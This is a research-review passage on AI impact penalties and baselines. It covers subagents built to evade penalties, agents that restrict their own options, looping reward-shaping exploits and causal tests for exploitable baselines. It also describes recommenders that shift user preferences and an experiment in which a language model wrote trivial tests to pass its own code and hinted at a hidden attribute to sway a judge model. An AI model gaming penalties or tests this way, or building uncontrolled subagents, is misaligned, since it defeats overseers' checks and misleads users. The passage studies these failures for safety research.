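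This distinction doesn't help under the stepwise baseline. The actual state and the baseline state are identical, so every fact about them is identical too, and a subagent cancels even a penalty based on twenty billion questions about the state.

In the inaction baseline, the agent never built a subagent. If the subagent changes the air pressure in Dhaka, the pressure therefore differs from the baseline by exactly as much as if the agent had changed it, so the agent gains nothing by delegating the work.

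Indexical penalties under the inaction baseline are harder to analyze. Let b be the value of some auxiliary goal in the baseline state, V the most the agent could now achieve toward that goal, and W the most the agent and subagent could achieve if both tried. W is at least as large as V, because two cooperating agents can do anything that one could do with the other's programmed help. It follows that:

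- A penalty on lost ability, max(b − V, 0), is at least as large as the same penalty on the pair, max(b − W, 0). If the agent keeps its own ability up to the baseline, the pair's ability is up to the baseline too.
- A penalty on gained ability, max(V − b, 0), may be far smaller than max(W − b, 0). If b and V are both 4 and W is 90, the penalty is zero although the pair has gained 86.

Relative reachability penalizes only losses, so a second agent doesn't cancel it. Attainable utility penalizes both losses and gains, and a second agent cancels only its restriction on gaining power. Armstrong remarks that, for keeping impact low, it would have been better to lose the restriction on losses and keep the one on gains. Naiff and Goel add that relative reachability isn't entirely safe either, because an agent that has become very powerful can do drastic things and still keep every state within reach.

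The penalty still restrains some gains. Suppose the subagent is about to step on the red button, and the auxiliary reward is given when any robot presses it. The agent could then collect the reward by waiting, so V rises and the agent incurs a penalty. The rule "don't become able to press the red button" has in effect become "don't press it". In the corridor, the subagent could still learn to teleport as long as it stayed off that button.

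| Deviation measure | Can the agent build a subagent without a penalty? | Does the subagent cancel the penalty under the stepwise baseline? | Under the inaction baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility | Probably | Yes | Mostly |

These are Armstrong's own verdicts. "Mostly" reflects the restraint on pressing the button, and "probably" reflects the missing proof about construction.

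To evade a penalty on gains, the agent has to give up control of the subagent. If the subagent would obey the agent's orders, its abilities would count as the agent's own. The penalty therefore gives the agent an incentive to build subagents that nobody controls, not even the agent that built them. Including the subagent's abilities in the penalty would require a definition of a subagent. Armstrong points out that the agent could use a rolling boulder for some jobs, and it makes no sense to ask where the boulder could have gone if it had decided otherwise. Naiff and Goel observe that the agent could also persuade a human to do the work.

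### The exchange over rollouts

Armstrong first blamed the deviation measure for the problem, and expected twenty billion questions to be safe. Victoria Krakovna replied that he was confusing the effects of the measure with those of the baseline. She suspected that twenty billion questions would fail under the stepwise baseline, and Armstrong came to agree. She also expected attainable utility to be safe under the inaction baseline, but he did not come to agree with that.

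They continued the discussion in the comments on Armstrong's *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*. The post's two results are that a subagent cancels every measure under the stepwise baseline, indexical or not, and that it makes no difference to non-indexical measures under the inaction baseline. The post leaves indexical measures under inaction baselines to a later post, and its version of the stepwise baseline has no inaction rollouts.

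Krakovna objected to the missing rollouts. Without them, a stepwise penalty misses all delayed effects, so an agent could escape it without any subagent. With rollouts, the penalty for building the subagent compares a future in which the subagent acts with one in which it doesn't exist. The agent incurs a penalty for the difference if at least one auxiliary reward is sensitive to it. She suggested that a designer could ensure this by including a reward for reaching any state other than the starting one.

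Armstrong answered that choosing such rewards would require a general way to identify subagents, which he thought might be impossible. Krakovna replied that her example required only a way to recognize the starting state. She was right, but almost anything else the agent did would also take the world out of its starting state, so her example doesn't show that building a subagent would incur a larger penalty than doing the job directly.

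Armstrong also argued that the penalty deters the agent from building a subagent only if building it brings a larger penalty than the alternatives. If the subagent will have fine control over the auxiliary rewards, building it might bring a smaller penalty than almost any other action. Doing nothing forever would bring a smaller one still, but designers want the agent to do something and will set the penalty weight low enough that it does.

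In an invented example, an agent that does a job itself earns 10 points and loses 7 in penalties. If it builds a subagent, it earns 9, because the work starts later, and loses 2. Naiff and Goel describe an apparently safe way to choose the penalty weight, which is to start so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent completes its task. At five times the original weight, both plans lose points overall. At four times, building the subagent gains 1 point and doing the job directly loses 18. A designer following this procedure would therefore first see the agent act by building a subagent. If the two penalties were swapped, the agent would do the job itself at any weight low enough for it to act at all.

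Krakovna accepted that the comparison was necessary, and said she had meant only to show that building a subagent doesn't avoid penalties. They also agreed that, with rollouts, building a subagent in effect replaces the stepwise baseline with an inaction baseline that starts when the subagent is built. Krakovna noted that the agent may benefit from this switch. On a winding road, a stepwise penalty with rollouts can penalize every turn of the wheel, because not turning would cause a crash, but an agent that has a subagent steer incurs no penalty after the first step.

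For a while, Armstrong thought the subagent could escape even this restraint. The rollouts assume that the agent does nothing, so the agent might take an almost harmless action to signal that the rollouts no longer described what was happening. But he later wrote that if the agent takes only the noop, the subagent can't distinguish the real world from the rollout, and so is never completely free. Neither writer estimated how large the remaining penalty would be in a realistic setting.

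### An agent that ties its own hands

Armstrong also argued that these penalties make an agent time-inconsistent, meaning it would give up some reward now to restrict its own later choices. An agent with a single fixed goal normally has no reason to do this, because it can decline the choices it doesn't want.

In his example, a robot earns a reward for reaching a blue button, and its auxiliary reward is for reaching a red one. The direct route to the blue button takes 8 steps and passes within three squares of the red button. A detour takes 46 steps but never comes closer than seven squares. Each step on either route changes how quickly the robot could reach the red button, and so adds to the penalty.

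But suppose the robot can temporarily disable its ability to move south, which it needs to reach the red button but never intended to use. It incurs one penalty for doing so and can then walk straight past without further penalty, because wherever it stands, it would have to wait for the ability to return before it could reach the button. Armstrong calculates that this scores better than either route.

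This exploit doesn't rely on the noop, and Armstrong shows that it also works with the starting-state and inaction baselines. The distance between two states depends on what the agent could do from each, so the agent can shrink the distance by limiting what it can do. In a follow-up post, he traces the inconsistency to this dependence on the agent's options rather than to the stepwise baseline restarting at every step. A penalty that depends only on the current and previous states, and not on the agent's options, is an ordinary reward function and gives the agent no incentive to limit itself in this way.

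He added that this is partly a matter of notation. A designer could describe "unable to go south" as part of the state instead of a change in the agent's options. The agent would then technically be time-consistent, but it would still put itself in that state. Armstrong came to see the subagent as a clear example of the same problem, since an agent can use a second machine to restrict itself precisely.

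Alex Turner, who proposed attainable utility, tried to close the loophole by replacing the auxiliary rewards with the task reward. He reasoned that an agent then couldn't get better at its task without increasing the penalty. Armstrong replied that the penalty still compares only the agent's own actions. A subagent could disable the agent so thoroughly that all the agent's actions had the same result, and then carry out the task.

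The agent could even avoid this version of the penalty while building the subagent. Suppose it programs the subagent to hold the agent back for one turn if construction finishes on time, but to start work immediately if construction finishes a turn late. Continuing to build and pausing for a turn then lead to the same expected reward, so building adds nothing to the penalty. Turner thought there was a significant chance that Armstrong was right about the underlying problem.

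### Theory without a direct test

The case against the stepwise baseline is theoretical, based on a short proof and hand-built examples. It shows what a score-maximizing agent would do if it could build a suitable subagent easily enough. Naiff and Goel restate the conclusions without testing them, and call for experiments on impact measures in toy worlds where the agent has an imperfect model of its surroundings.

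The closest experiment concerns a different safety design, in which people can stop an agent by pressing a button. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) simulates an agent that runs a car factory and can build a second assembly line controlled by a subagent. One kind of subagent stops when the main agent sends a signal, and the other keeps making petrol cars whatever happens. One version of the main agent was indifferent to building the unstoppable kind. A modified version avoided building it, but gained a weak incentive to lobby. The simulation shows that a small change in an agent's objective can determine whether it builds a subagent it can't stop. It doesn't test an impact penalty or a stepwise baseline.

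Researchers still build on attainable utility. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* uses arbitrary scoring functions instead of calculating what the agent could achieve. A scoring function that rated building a subagent as dangerous could penalize that step, but an agent that then did nothing would still match the default. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* makes an extension of attainable utility one of five parts of an agent's objective, alongside deference to humans, keeping the off-switch available, truthfulness and the task reward. The objective ranks these parts by strict differences in weight, so an agent that escaped the impact penalty would still have to satisfy the others.

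## Theory: when reward shaping changes what an agent does

Designers use an impact penalty to change an agent's final behavior, and a shaping reward to speed up learning without changing that behavior. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. Because an untrained agent rarely reaches the goal by chance, they also rewarded progress toward it. According to Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, the agent learned to ride in circles, collecting shaping rewards without reaching the goal.

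*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) explains that early shaping schemes went wrong in this way because they rewarded an agent for entering a promising area but didn't penalize it for leaving, so it could collect the reward repeatedly by leaving and coming back. The baseline for progress is the agent's previous state, which is also where the stepwise inaction baseline starts. By moving away from the goal, the agent worsens its baseline, then earns a reward for improving on it. The plant that runs idle machines before its paid days does the same thing.

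### A loop that pays

Suppose a cyclist starts at point A, two steps from the goal, and point B is one step from it. The cyclist earns 1 point for every step toward the goal, nothing for a step away, and 10 points for arriving. With a discount factor of 0.99, riding straight to the goal is worth 1 + 0.99 × 11, or 11.89 points. Riding back and forth between A and B earns 1 point per loop forever, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50 points.

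The agent therefore never finishes. The designer could fix this by raising the reward for arriving to about 49 points, but the reward needed depends on the discount factor. At 0.999, the loop is worth about 500 points.

### Charging for the way back

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced bugs of this kind to shaping rewards that lack a particular form. In that form, the designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and gives the agent a shaping reward of

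F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Over n steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The sum telescopes because what the agent gains by arriving in a state cancels what it loses by leaving. If the task never ends, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows. This leaves only −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent started, not on what it did. Shaping therefore shifts every policy's total by the same amount, so the best policy without shaping is still the best with it.

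In the bicycle example, let Φ be 1 at B and 0 at A and at the goal. Riding from A to B now earns 0.99 points. Riding back loses 1 point, which is discounted to 0.99 because it comes one step later, so the loop earns exactly zero however often the agent repeats it. Riding straight to the goal is worth 9.9 points, the same as without shaping. The agent can still worsen its baseline by riding away, but the penalty for doing so cancels any reward it later gets for riding back.

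Without the γ in the formula, an agent could ride to B, collect 1 point and stay there. With it, the agent earns 0.99 for arriving and then loses 0.01 on every step it stays, and the discounted losses add up to 0.99, which cancels the gain. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) note in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that γ must be the same discount factor the agent uses in learning.

Individual steps in a loop can still earn a positive shaping reward. As Bahrpeyma stresses, the theorem shows only that no policy can raise its total by looping.

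*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that, if the designer knows nothing more about the environment, any shaping reward without this form might make a worse policy look best.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* gives another explanation for why a fixed potential is harmless. An agent that learns with the shaping reward makes the same updates as one that learns without it but uses the potentials as its initial estimates of each state's value. Under many common rules for choosing actions, the two agents behave identically. Experience can therefore correct a bad potential, just as it can correct bad initial estimates.

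### Potentials that change during training

In practice, a potential often changes while the agent learns, for instance because the training program computes it from estimates that keep improving. The baseline can then move even when the agent stays where it is. Devlin and Kudenko prove that the guarantee survives if the shaping reward has the form

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s, and t′ is the time at which it arrived in s′. When the agent leaves a state, it loses the potential that the state had when it arrived, even if the potential has changed since.

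The guarantee fails if the amounts for arriving and leaving don't match. Suppose the potential measures how novel a place is, and the program looks it up again when the cyclist leaves. B might have a potential of 1 when the cyclist arrives and 0 when the cyclist leaves, then return to 1 while the cyclist is away. The cyclist would gain 0.99 points on each visit and lose nothing by leaving, so riding the loop would again earn points.

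Devlin and Kudenko tested their result with potentials that carried no useful information. An agent in a maze lost 1 point per step and gained 100 for reaching the exit. In one version, each time the agent entered a square, the program gave that square a new random potential between 0 and 50. In another, the potential was a random number between 0 and the distance to the exit, which tended to draw the agent away from the exit. Agents in both versions learned more slowly than an agent without shaping, but they still found the shortest route, which took 41 steps. The result contradicted a published view that an agent's learning can't converge until the potential has converged.

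With several agents, the guarantee is weaker. Shaping preserves the set of Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy, but it can change which one the agents reach. In a game from the same paper, two agents could take a safe 5 points or try to coordinate for 10, at the risk of losing 10 if their choices didn't match. Without shaping, they learned the best joint policy less than 10% of the time. Random shaping made this more common by changing what they explored.

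Modern training methods make it easier to break the match by accident. Many programs store past steps and train on them again later. Bahrpeyma points out that if the program recomputes the potential of the state the agent entered but keeps the old value for the state it left, the terms no longer cancel. Recomputing both with the current potential restores the original form for that step. But the agent then learns from a reward that changes with every update, and the theorem doesn't cover how well it will learn.

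### Rewards left over when an episode ends

Most training uses episodes that stop at a goal or a time limit. In these episodes, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) doesn't shrink to zero, and the agent's actions affect its value because they affect where the episode ends.

Grześ gives an example with two goals. The first is worth nothing but has a potential of 1,000, while the second is worth 100 points and has a potential of 10. From a neighboring state with a potential of 0, moving to the first goal earns 1,000γ and moving to the second earns 100 + 10γ. The agent chooses the worthless goal whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. It would lose the potential it gained if it left the goal, but the episode ends before it can leave.

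Grześ earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last step. This only moves the problem one step back, because the agent then keeps the potential of the state just before the goal. The solution in the 2017 paper is to set the potential to zero in whatever state an episode ends. The shaping reward on the last step then cancels all the potential the agent has accumulated.

This rule also applies when the episode ends because time runs out. Otherwise, an agent that could predict the time limit would gain by being in a high-potential state when the episode ended. A state where one episode stops can keep its usual potential in other episodes that pass through it.

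### Potentials learned from advice

Designers often find it easier to say which actions they favor than to assign a potential to every state. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) gives a way to convert such advice into potentials. While the agent learns its task, the program learns a potential Φ(s, a) for each action a in each state s. It adjusts these potentials until the shaping reward, γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), equals the advice on average.

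Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the method on a simplified bicycle problem, a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner. The advice was a point for every move right or down. An agent that received these points as a plain bonus found a loop that kept earning them, and it got worse with time. An agent with the learned potentials reached the goal sooner than one without advice. They argued that the method changes the value of each action only by its initial potential, Φ₀(s, a), so the best policy would stay the same if every potential started at zero.

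Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, showed in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) that this is wrong. The initial potential is the right correction only for the first action of a run. If the agent takes action a in state s at time t, the shaping rewards from then on add up to −Φₜ(s, a), which uses the current potential. This amount can differ between actions in the same state, so it can change which action looks best.

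The terms still cancel over the whole run, but the agent gains γΦ(s, a) as part of its reward for the previous step and loses Φ(s, a) after it chooses a. When it compares actions, it counts only future rewards, so it includes the loss but not the gain. If the potential depends only on the state, the loss is the same for every action and does not affect the choice.

Behboudian and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a two-by-two grid, with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Reaching the goal earned 1 point, the discount factor was 0.3, and deliberately bad advice gave a point for every move away from the goal. From a square next to the goal, entering it is worth 1 point, while moving away first and then returning is worth 0.3², or 0.09. For an agent that otherwise heads straight for the goal, the method would learn a potential of 0 for entering and −1 for moving away. Subtracting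 these potentials from the two values gives 1 for entering and 1.09 for moving away, so the agent moves away.

In the experiment, the agent with bad advice never settled on the shortest route, even when it explored more at the start. Harutyunyan and colleagues had tested only helpful advice, which didn't expose the flaw. Adding Φₜ(s, a) back when the agent chooses an action ranks the actions correctly again, and the corrected agent found the shortest route. But it learned more slowly than an agent without advice, even when the advice was good. Good advice pushes the potentials further below zero as learning goes on, so the correction subtracts more from a recommended action than the earlier shaping rewards had added.

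Behboudian and colleagues instead recommend leaving the reward unchanged. Their method uses the advice to bias the agent's choice of actions and gradually reduces that bias to zero. It sped up learning when the advice was good, and the agent still learned the best policy when the advice was bad.

Even when learned potentials depend only on states, the agent's behavior affects future potentials if a program computes them from the agent's value estimates or current policy. Bahrpeyma argues that the guarantee then applies to a larger problem, whose states include the learner's internal state, and doesn't automatically carry over to the original task. The agent still can't gain by influencing its own potentials as long as the amounts for arriving at a state and leaving it match. Problems are more likely to arise during learning, because the agent's estimates for two actions may date from times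 when the state had different potentials.

Lidayan and colleagues (2025), whose work Bahrpeyma reviews, prove a weaker guarantee for potentials that depend on the agent's whole history. If the potential is bounded and only rises during training, the agent's policy eventually comes arbitrarily close to the best one. This is because such a potential must eventually level off, so it can't keep giving the agent a large advantage.

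### Bonuses that the agent pays back

Some useful shaping rewards have no natural potential. A curiosity bonus, for example, rewards an agent for visiting unfamiliar states, and it can distract the agent from its task. Bahrpeyma describes a method by Forbes and colleagues (2024) that gives the agent such a bonus but deducts the full amount, adjusted for discounting, by the end of the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 1 point requires a deduction of about 1.1 points ten steps later. The method keeps the essential feature of a potential, that the agent can't keep what it gains, without requiring the designer to assign potentials to states.

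A 2025 method from the same group uses the agent's own estimates of future reward to adjust the bonus whenever the bonus would make a worse action look better than the best one, and it doesn't require full repayment. In Montezuma's Revenge, a video game that requires long exploration, this preserved the benefit of curiosity, while earlier corrections did no better than exploration without shaping. But the guarantee assumes that training converges to stable policies.

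### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers the best policy, not what a particular program will learn in a limited time, and it doesn't show that shaping speeds up learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025), cited by Bahrpeyma, found that adding the same number to every potential affected how well shaping worked with neural networks, though in theory it should make no difference.

The guarantee also applies only when the designer adds a shaping reward to a task reward. Bahrpeyma notes that language-model training with human feedback may replace the task reward with a learned one. The theorem then doesn't apply unless someone proves a specific link between the learned reward and the task reward. Another approach divides a finished text's score among its words or word fragments. This leaves the total unchanged, but the guarantee still needs a separate proof.

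Even where the theorem applies, potential-based shaping preserves any mistakes in the task reward. If a robot's task reward ignores vases, shaping will help it learn the quickest route, even if that route breaks them. If the task reward is a payment measured against a baseline that the agent can inflate, inflating the baseline remains just as profitable with shaping.

Putting the payment itself into telescoping form does not solve this problem either. Suppose the power company paid the plant $50 for every unit its use fell from one day to the next, and charged $50 for every unit it rose. Ignoring discounting, the plant would gain nothing by running idle machines to inflate its baseline, because it would pay $1,000 when its use rose from 100 to 120 units and get the $1,000 back when its use fell again. But the total payment would depend only on the first and last days, so the plant could collect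 $5,000 by shutting down on the last day alone. Setting the final potential to zero would prevent this, but the plant would then receive the same total whatever it did, so the contract would give it no reason to save electricity. An impact penalty in this form would likewise have no effect on which policy is best.

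## Theory: causal tests for whether a baseline can be exploited

The guarantee for shaping depends on the exact form of the reward, and few rules with a baseline have that form. Causal influence diagrams provide a more general test that requires only a diagram of what influences what, not a formula for the reward. The designer draws a node for each decision the agent makes, each quantity it tries to maximize (a utility), and each other relevant fact (a chance event). An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly influences the second. If the second node is a decision, the arrow also means that the agent knows the first node's value when it decides.

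### The path test

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) define an agent as having an instrumental control incentive on a variable if influencing that variable is a way for the agent to gain utility. They prove that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive if and only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to a utility.

In the example of the plant that runs idle machines, the decision is how much electricity to use on the five measuring days. It influences two utilities, the electricity bill and the payment, and it reaches the payment through the baseline:

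use on measuring days → baseline → payment

The manager can therefore have a reason to control the baseline. If the company set the baseline from the records of similar plants elsewhere, the arrow into the baseline would disappear, and the manager would no longer have a reason to control it, whatever the price of electricity.

The definition behind the test compares what the agent gets from its best plan with what it would get from the same plan if the variable alone took the value it would have had under a different decision. If the amounts differ, the agent has a control incentive. Suppose there are thirty paid days and the plant's machinery can use at most 120 units a day. The best plan is to run the idle machines, which leaves the plant $25,000 ahead. If the manager did this but the baseline still came out at 100, the plant would lose $5,000. If no path runs from the decision through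 the variable to the utility, the two amounts are always equal, because either the decision can't change the variable or the variable can't change the utility.

With only three paid days, inflating the baseline costs $5,000 and brings in $3,000, so the manager does better to run the plant normally. The manager still has an incentive under the definition, which counts the benefit of moving the baseline but not the cost of doing so. A baseline of 120 would be worth $3,000 if it cost nothing to produce. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagram alone can't show how strong an incentive is.

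*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) explains that an earlier definition was too broad because it included events an agent has no way to bring about. For example, the manager would gain if the company doubled its payment rate, but no arrow runs from the plant's electricity use to the rate, so wanting a higher rate can't affect the manager's plans.

Even where there is a path, the actual numbers may leave no incentive. A company that capped the plant's baseline at 100 units would leave the path in place but make inflating it worthless. According to Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, nobody has established how often an incentive that a diagram allows actually exists.

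Carey also extends the test to agents that make several decisions by examining one decision at a time and treating the others as chance events. The test can then distinguish between baselines used in impact penalties, because a path runs through the stepwise baseline but not through the inaction baseline.

A baseline can pass this test and still create a bad incentive through the outcome. Carey describes a system that recommends posts and incurs a penalty if users' opinions move away from a baseline. The penalty adds an arrow from opinions to utility, so the system has a reason to control opinions to keep them near the baseline. Interference under the starting-state baseline arises in the same way.

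### Scoring the agent as if the baseline had not moved

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove the path from the agent's score and leave the world as it is. They call a variable delicate if designers find it hard to say what value it should have and an agent could easily do harm by influencing it on purpose. The agent's score then uses its real action but replaces the delicate variable with the value it would have had under a fixed default action. If a is the action, ā the default and Z the delicate variable, the score changes from U(a, Z(a)) to

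U(a, Z(ā))

This turns the comparison in the definition of a control incentive into the score itself. For the plant, let Z be the baseline and let the default be normal operation, so that Z(ā) is 100 units. Over thirty paid days, the payments minus the cost of wasted electricity would be:

| Plan | Baseline as measured | Baseline held at its default |
|---|---|---|
| Run normally throughout | $0 | $0 |
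| Run idle machines, then return to 100 units | $25,000 | −$5,000 |
| Run normally, then cut use to 80 units | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Run idle machines, then cut use to 80 units | $55,000 | $25,000 |

If the company holds the baseline at its default, running the idle machines always costs the plant $5,000, while a real saving earns as much as before. But to do this, the company has to know that the plant would have used 100 units, and it introduced the five-day average because it didn't know that.

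Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to fill in the missing value. The designer can simulate a trusted policy, apply a rule for how the variable usually changes, or freeze the variable at its present value. In every case, the estimate must not depend, even indirectly, on the action the agent is choosing. An estimate that meets this condition may be wrong, but the agent can't exploit it. If the company guesses 110 units, it pays the plant $500 a day for nothing, but the manager can't raise the figure.

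Their worked example shows how freezing a variable in the agent's score differs from forbidding the agent to change it. An agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point. A short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person. An agent whose score treats the person's position as frozen takes the long path, because it gets no credit for pushing the person.

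But the agent freezes the position anew at each decision, so if the person is already in the river, it takes the short path. When Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path, which raised its average reward to 1.43. The frozen value resembles a stepwise baseline because the agent's past actions can change it. But the agent has no incentive to change it, because no decision earns credit for its effect on the frozen value.

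### A language model that writes its own tests

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies the path test to a method for training short-sighted agents. The method trains each step only on its immediate reward and an overseer's judgment of how useful the step looks for the future. The paper proves that such an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives it an incentive to control all of them.

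An experiment tested this on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model that first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. A grader checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the whole problem, so the model could influence the standard used to judge its code. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests and passed them with code that did badly on separate, better tests. With the short-sighted method, its measured score was lower but its code was better.

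The incentive returned when the researchers let real outcomes affect the overseer's approval again. In another task, the model had to rewrite a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality before a decision on the loan. In one version, approval of the rewrite depended on what a frozen copy of a model decided. The model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, which influenced the frozen model's decision. Even when real outcomes don't affect approval, the agent has an incentive to make a step look better to the overseer than it is.

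### When the baseline is what people want

Many systems are supposed to be judged by how well they satisfy people's preferences. A recommender system, which chooses what to show users, can influence those preferences. In Everitt and colleagues' diagram, posts affect the user's opinions, which in turn affect clicks. Emotional users may be easier to predict, for example, so a system rewarded for clicks has an incentive to make users emotional. The suggested fix is to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. This works only if that model leaves out the effect of earlier posts.

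Farquhar and colleagues (2022) tested this kind of repair in a simulation with ten types of users and ten types of articles. Users grow more interested in whatever they see. Recommenders earn a point per click, and every ten steps copies of the highest scorers replace the lowest scorers, which favors recommenders that have made their users more predictable. Calculating the scores from frozen or simulated preferences slowed the drift in users' tastes with no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time.

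Tastes still drifted, and even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate variable is stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues think political views might be fairly stable, because such views already withstand pressure from many directions, but they know of no general way to prove stability. They also note that stability would fail if the content that most interests a user also happened to radicalize them.

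Carey recommends an impact penalty instead when designers want to prevent all drift from a known baseline, whatever the cause. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) try something close to this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They train a model on users' past choices to predict how an undeployed recommender would change users' preferences. They then compare the predicted preferences with two baselines: the user's initial preferences and the "natural" ones the user would develop if shown random items. The random feed stands in for having no recommender, though it still reflects what content exists.

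The comparison asks how much users would have valued the items they chose if they had held the baseline preferences. Since nobody can observe real preferences directly, Carroll and colleagues used simulated users, with 10,000 histories of ten steps each. They built the simulation so that a recommender could gain by shifting tastes. With full knowledge of how the simulated users change, the average total scores were:

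| Recommender | Under actual preferences | Under initial preferences | Under natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty got the most engagement, but it did so by giving users tastes for things they would not otherwise have valued. The penalized versions were trained on the sum of all three columns, so their better results on the last two are unsurprising. Their loss of engagement is more informative. It was about 30% for the long-term recommender, though Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight.

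In practice, designers would have only the learned model of users. For the worst recommender, an unpenalized system trained on simulated choices, this model estimated a score of 1.48 under natural preferences, when the true score was −1.83. It still ranked the penalized system above the unpenalized one.

The penalty also leaves the path in place. One part of the score still depends on users' actual preferences, and the other two do as well because users pick items according to their current tastes. The recommender therefore still has an incentive to influence those tastes, though the penalty gives it an incentive to keep them near the baselines.

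### Which preferences should count

If preferences change, someone has to decide which ones a system should satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) represents a person's preferences at each moment as a reward function that the AI's actions can change, and compares eight ways of scoring the AI.

In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and rates the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, and he rates each one after that at +100. If the AI's score uses his preferences at each step, the total is 0 after two steps and +100 after three, so the AI converts him. It doesn't convert him if the score uses only his initial preferences. But if Bob is already a believer when the AI learns those preferences, it will keep him a believer, even if he would otherwise change his mind.

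| Preferences used for scoring | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Those held at each step | Rewards the AI for making people easier to satisfy |
| Those held at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to being influenced |
| Those held at the start | Can lock them in, or leave the person unhappy later |
| Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on improving on that natural course, and can still push people off it |
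| Those held at each step, with any change to their natural course forbidden | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Those held now, looking one step ahead | Can favor clickbait, and limits what the AI can do |
| One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it, and the AI can still push people away from it |
| Every set the person could come to hold, none of which may rate the result below doing nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

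Carroll and colleagues argue that the usual way of training language models on human feedback resembles scoring by final preferences, because people judge an answer after reading it. A model can then score higher by flattering them or hiding information.

The natural-preference baseline is the counterpart of the inaction baseline, and the AI can't move it. It still fails in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he won't pursue it unless the AI encourages him, and he would hate life as a poet. Without the AI, he would go on wanting to be a poet. A score based on his natural preferences therefore rewards the AI for making him a poet and keeping him one, even though he would then rate every step at −10.

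The path test doesn't detect this problem, because Derek's new preferences have no effect on the score. They are a side effect of giving him what he used to want. Carey defines a broader impact incentive, which exists if every optimal policy moves a variable away from its value under some baseline policy. Such an incentive is possible in any diagram where the decision influences both the variable and the utility, even by separate paths. This criterion covers Derek's case, but it would also flag a great many harmless effects.

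The last scoring rule in the table comes closest to guaranteeing that nobody ends up worse off. The AI may influence a person only if every version of that person would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. Bob's two versions disagree, so the AI does nothing. A designer might accept that for conspiracy theories, but the same numbers could describe someone who dislikes exercise until the AI gets them into the habit. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics can't always identify the right objective, and that designers must either accept a very cautious system or judge for themselves which influence is legitimate. Their examples are tiny and prove only that each rule can fail, but the examples assume full knowledge of people's preferences, so better measurement wouldn't solve the problem.

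Some later work questions whether there is an independent baseline to recover. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if people form preferences through interaction with a system, the system helps produce the signals it is supposed to optimize. Kanwal and Tran (2026), cited in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), propose that the goal of alignment should be to regulate that influence.

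### Getting the diagram and the default right

All these results depend on the causal diagram being correct. Suppose the power company sets a plant's baseline from the electricity use of similar plants, but the same owner controls several of them. The owner can then inflate the baseline by wasting electricity at those plants. If the designer's diagram omits the arrow from the owner's decisions to the other plants' electricity use, the test will wrongly show that the baseline can't be exploited. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a learning agent normally has no access to the full causal model and has to rely on the assumptions in its diagram.

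Two recent proposals automate part of the work of drawing causal diagrams. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives a procedure for adding utility nodes to a causal graph, but someone must first supply a correct graph. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), a language-model agent draws its own diagram and revises it as it acts. People can inspect the diagram, which helps, but they may miss an arrow that the agent also missed.

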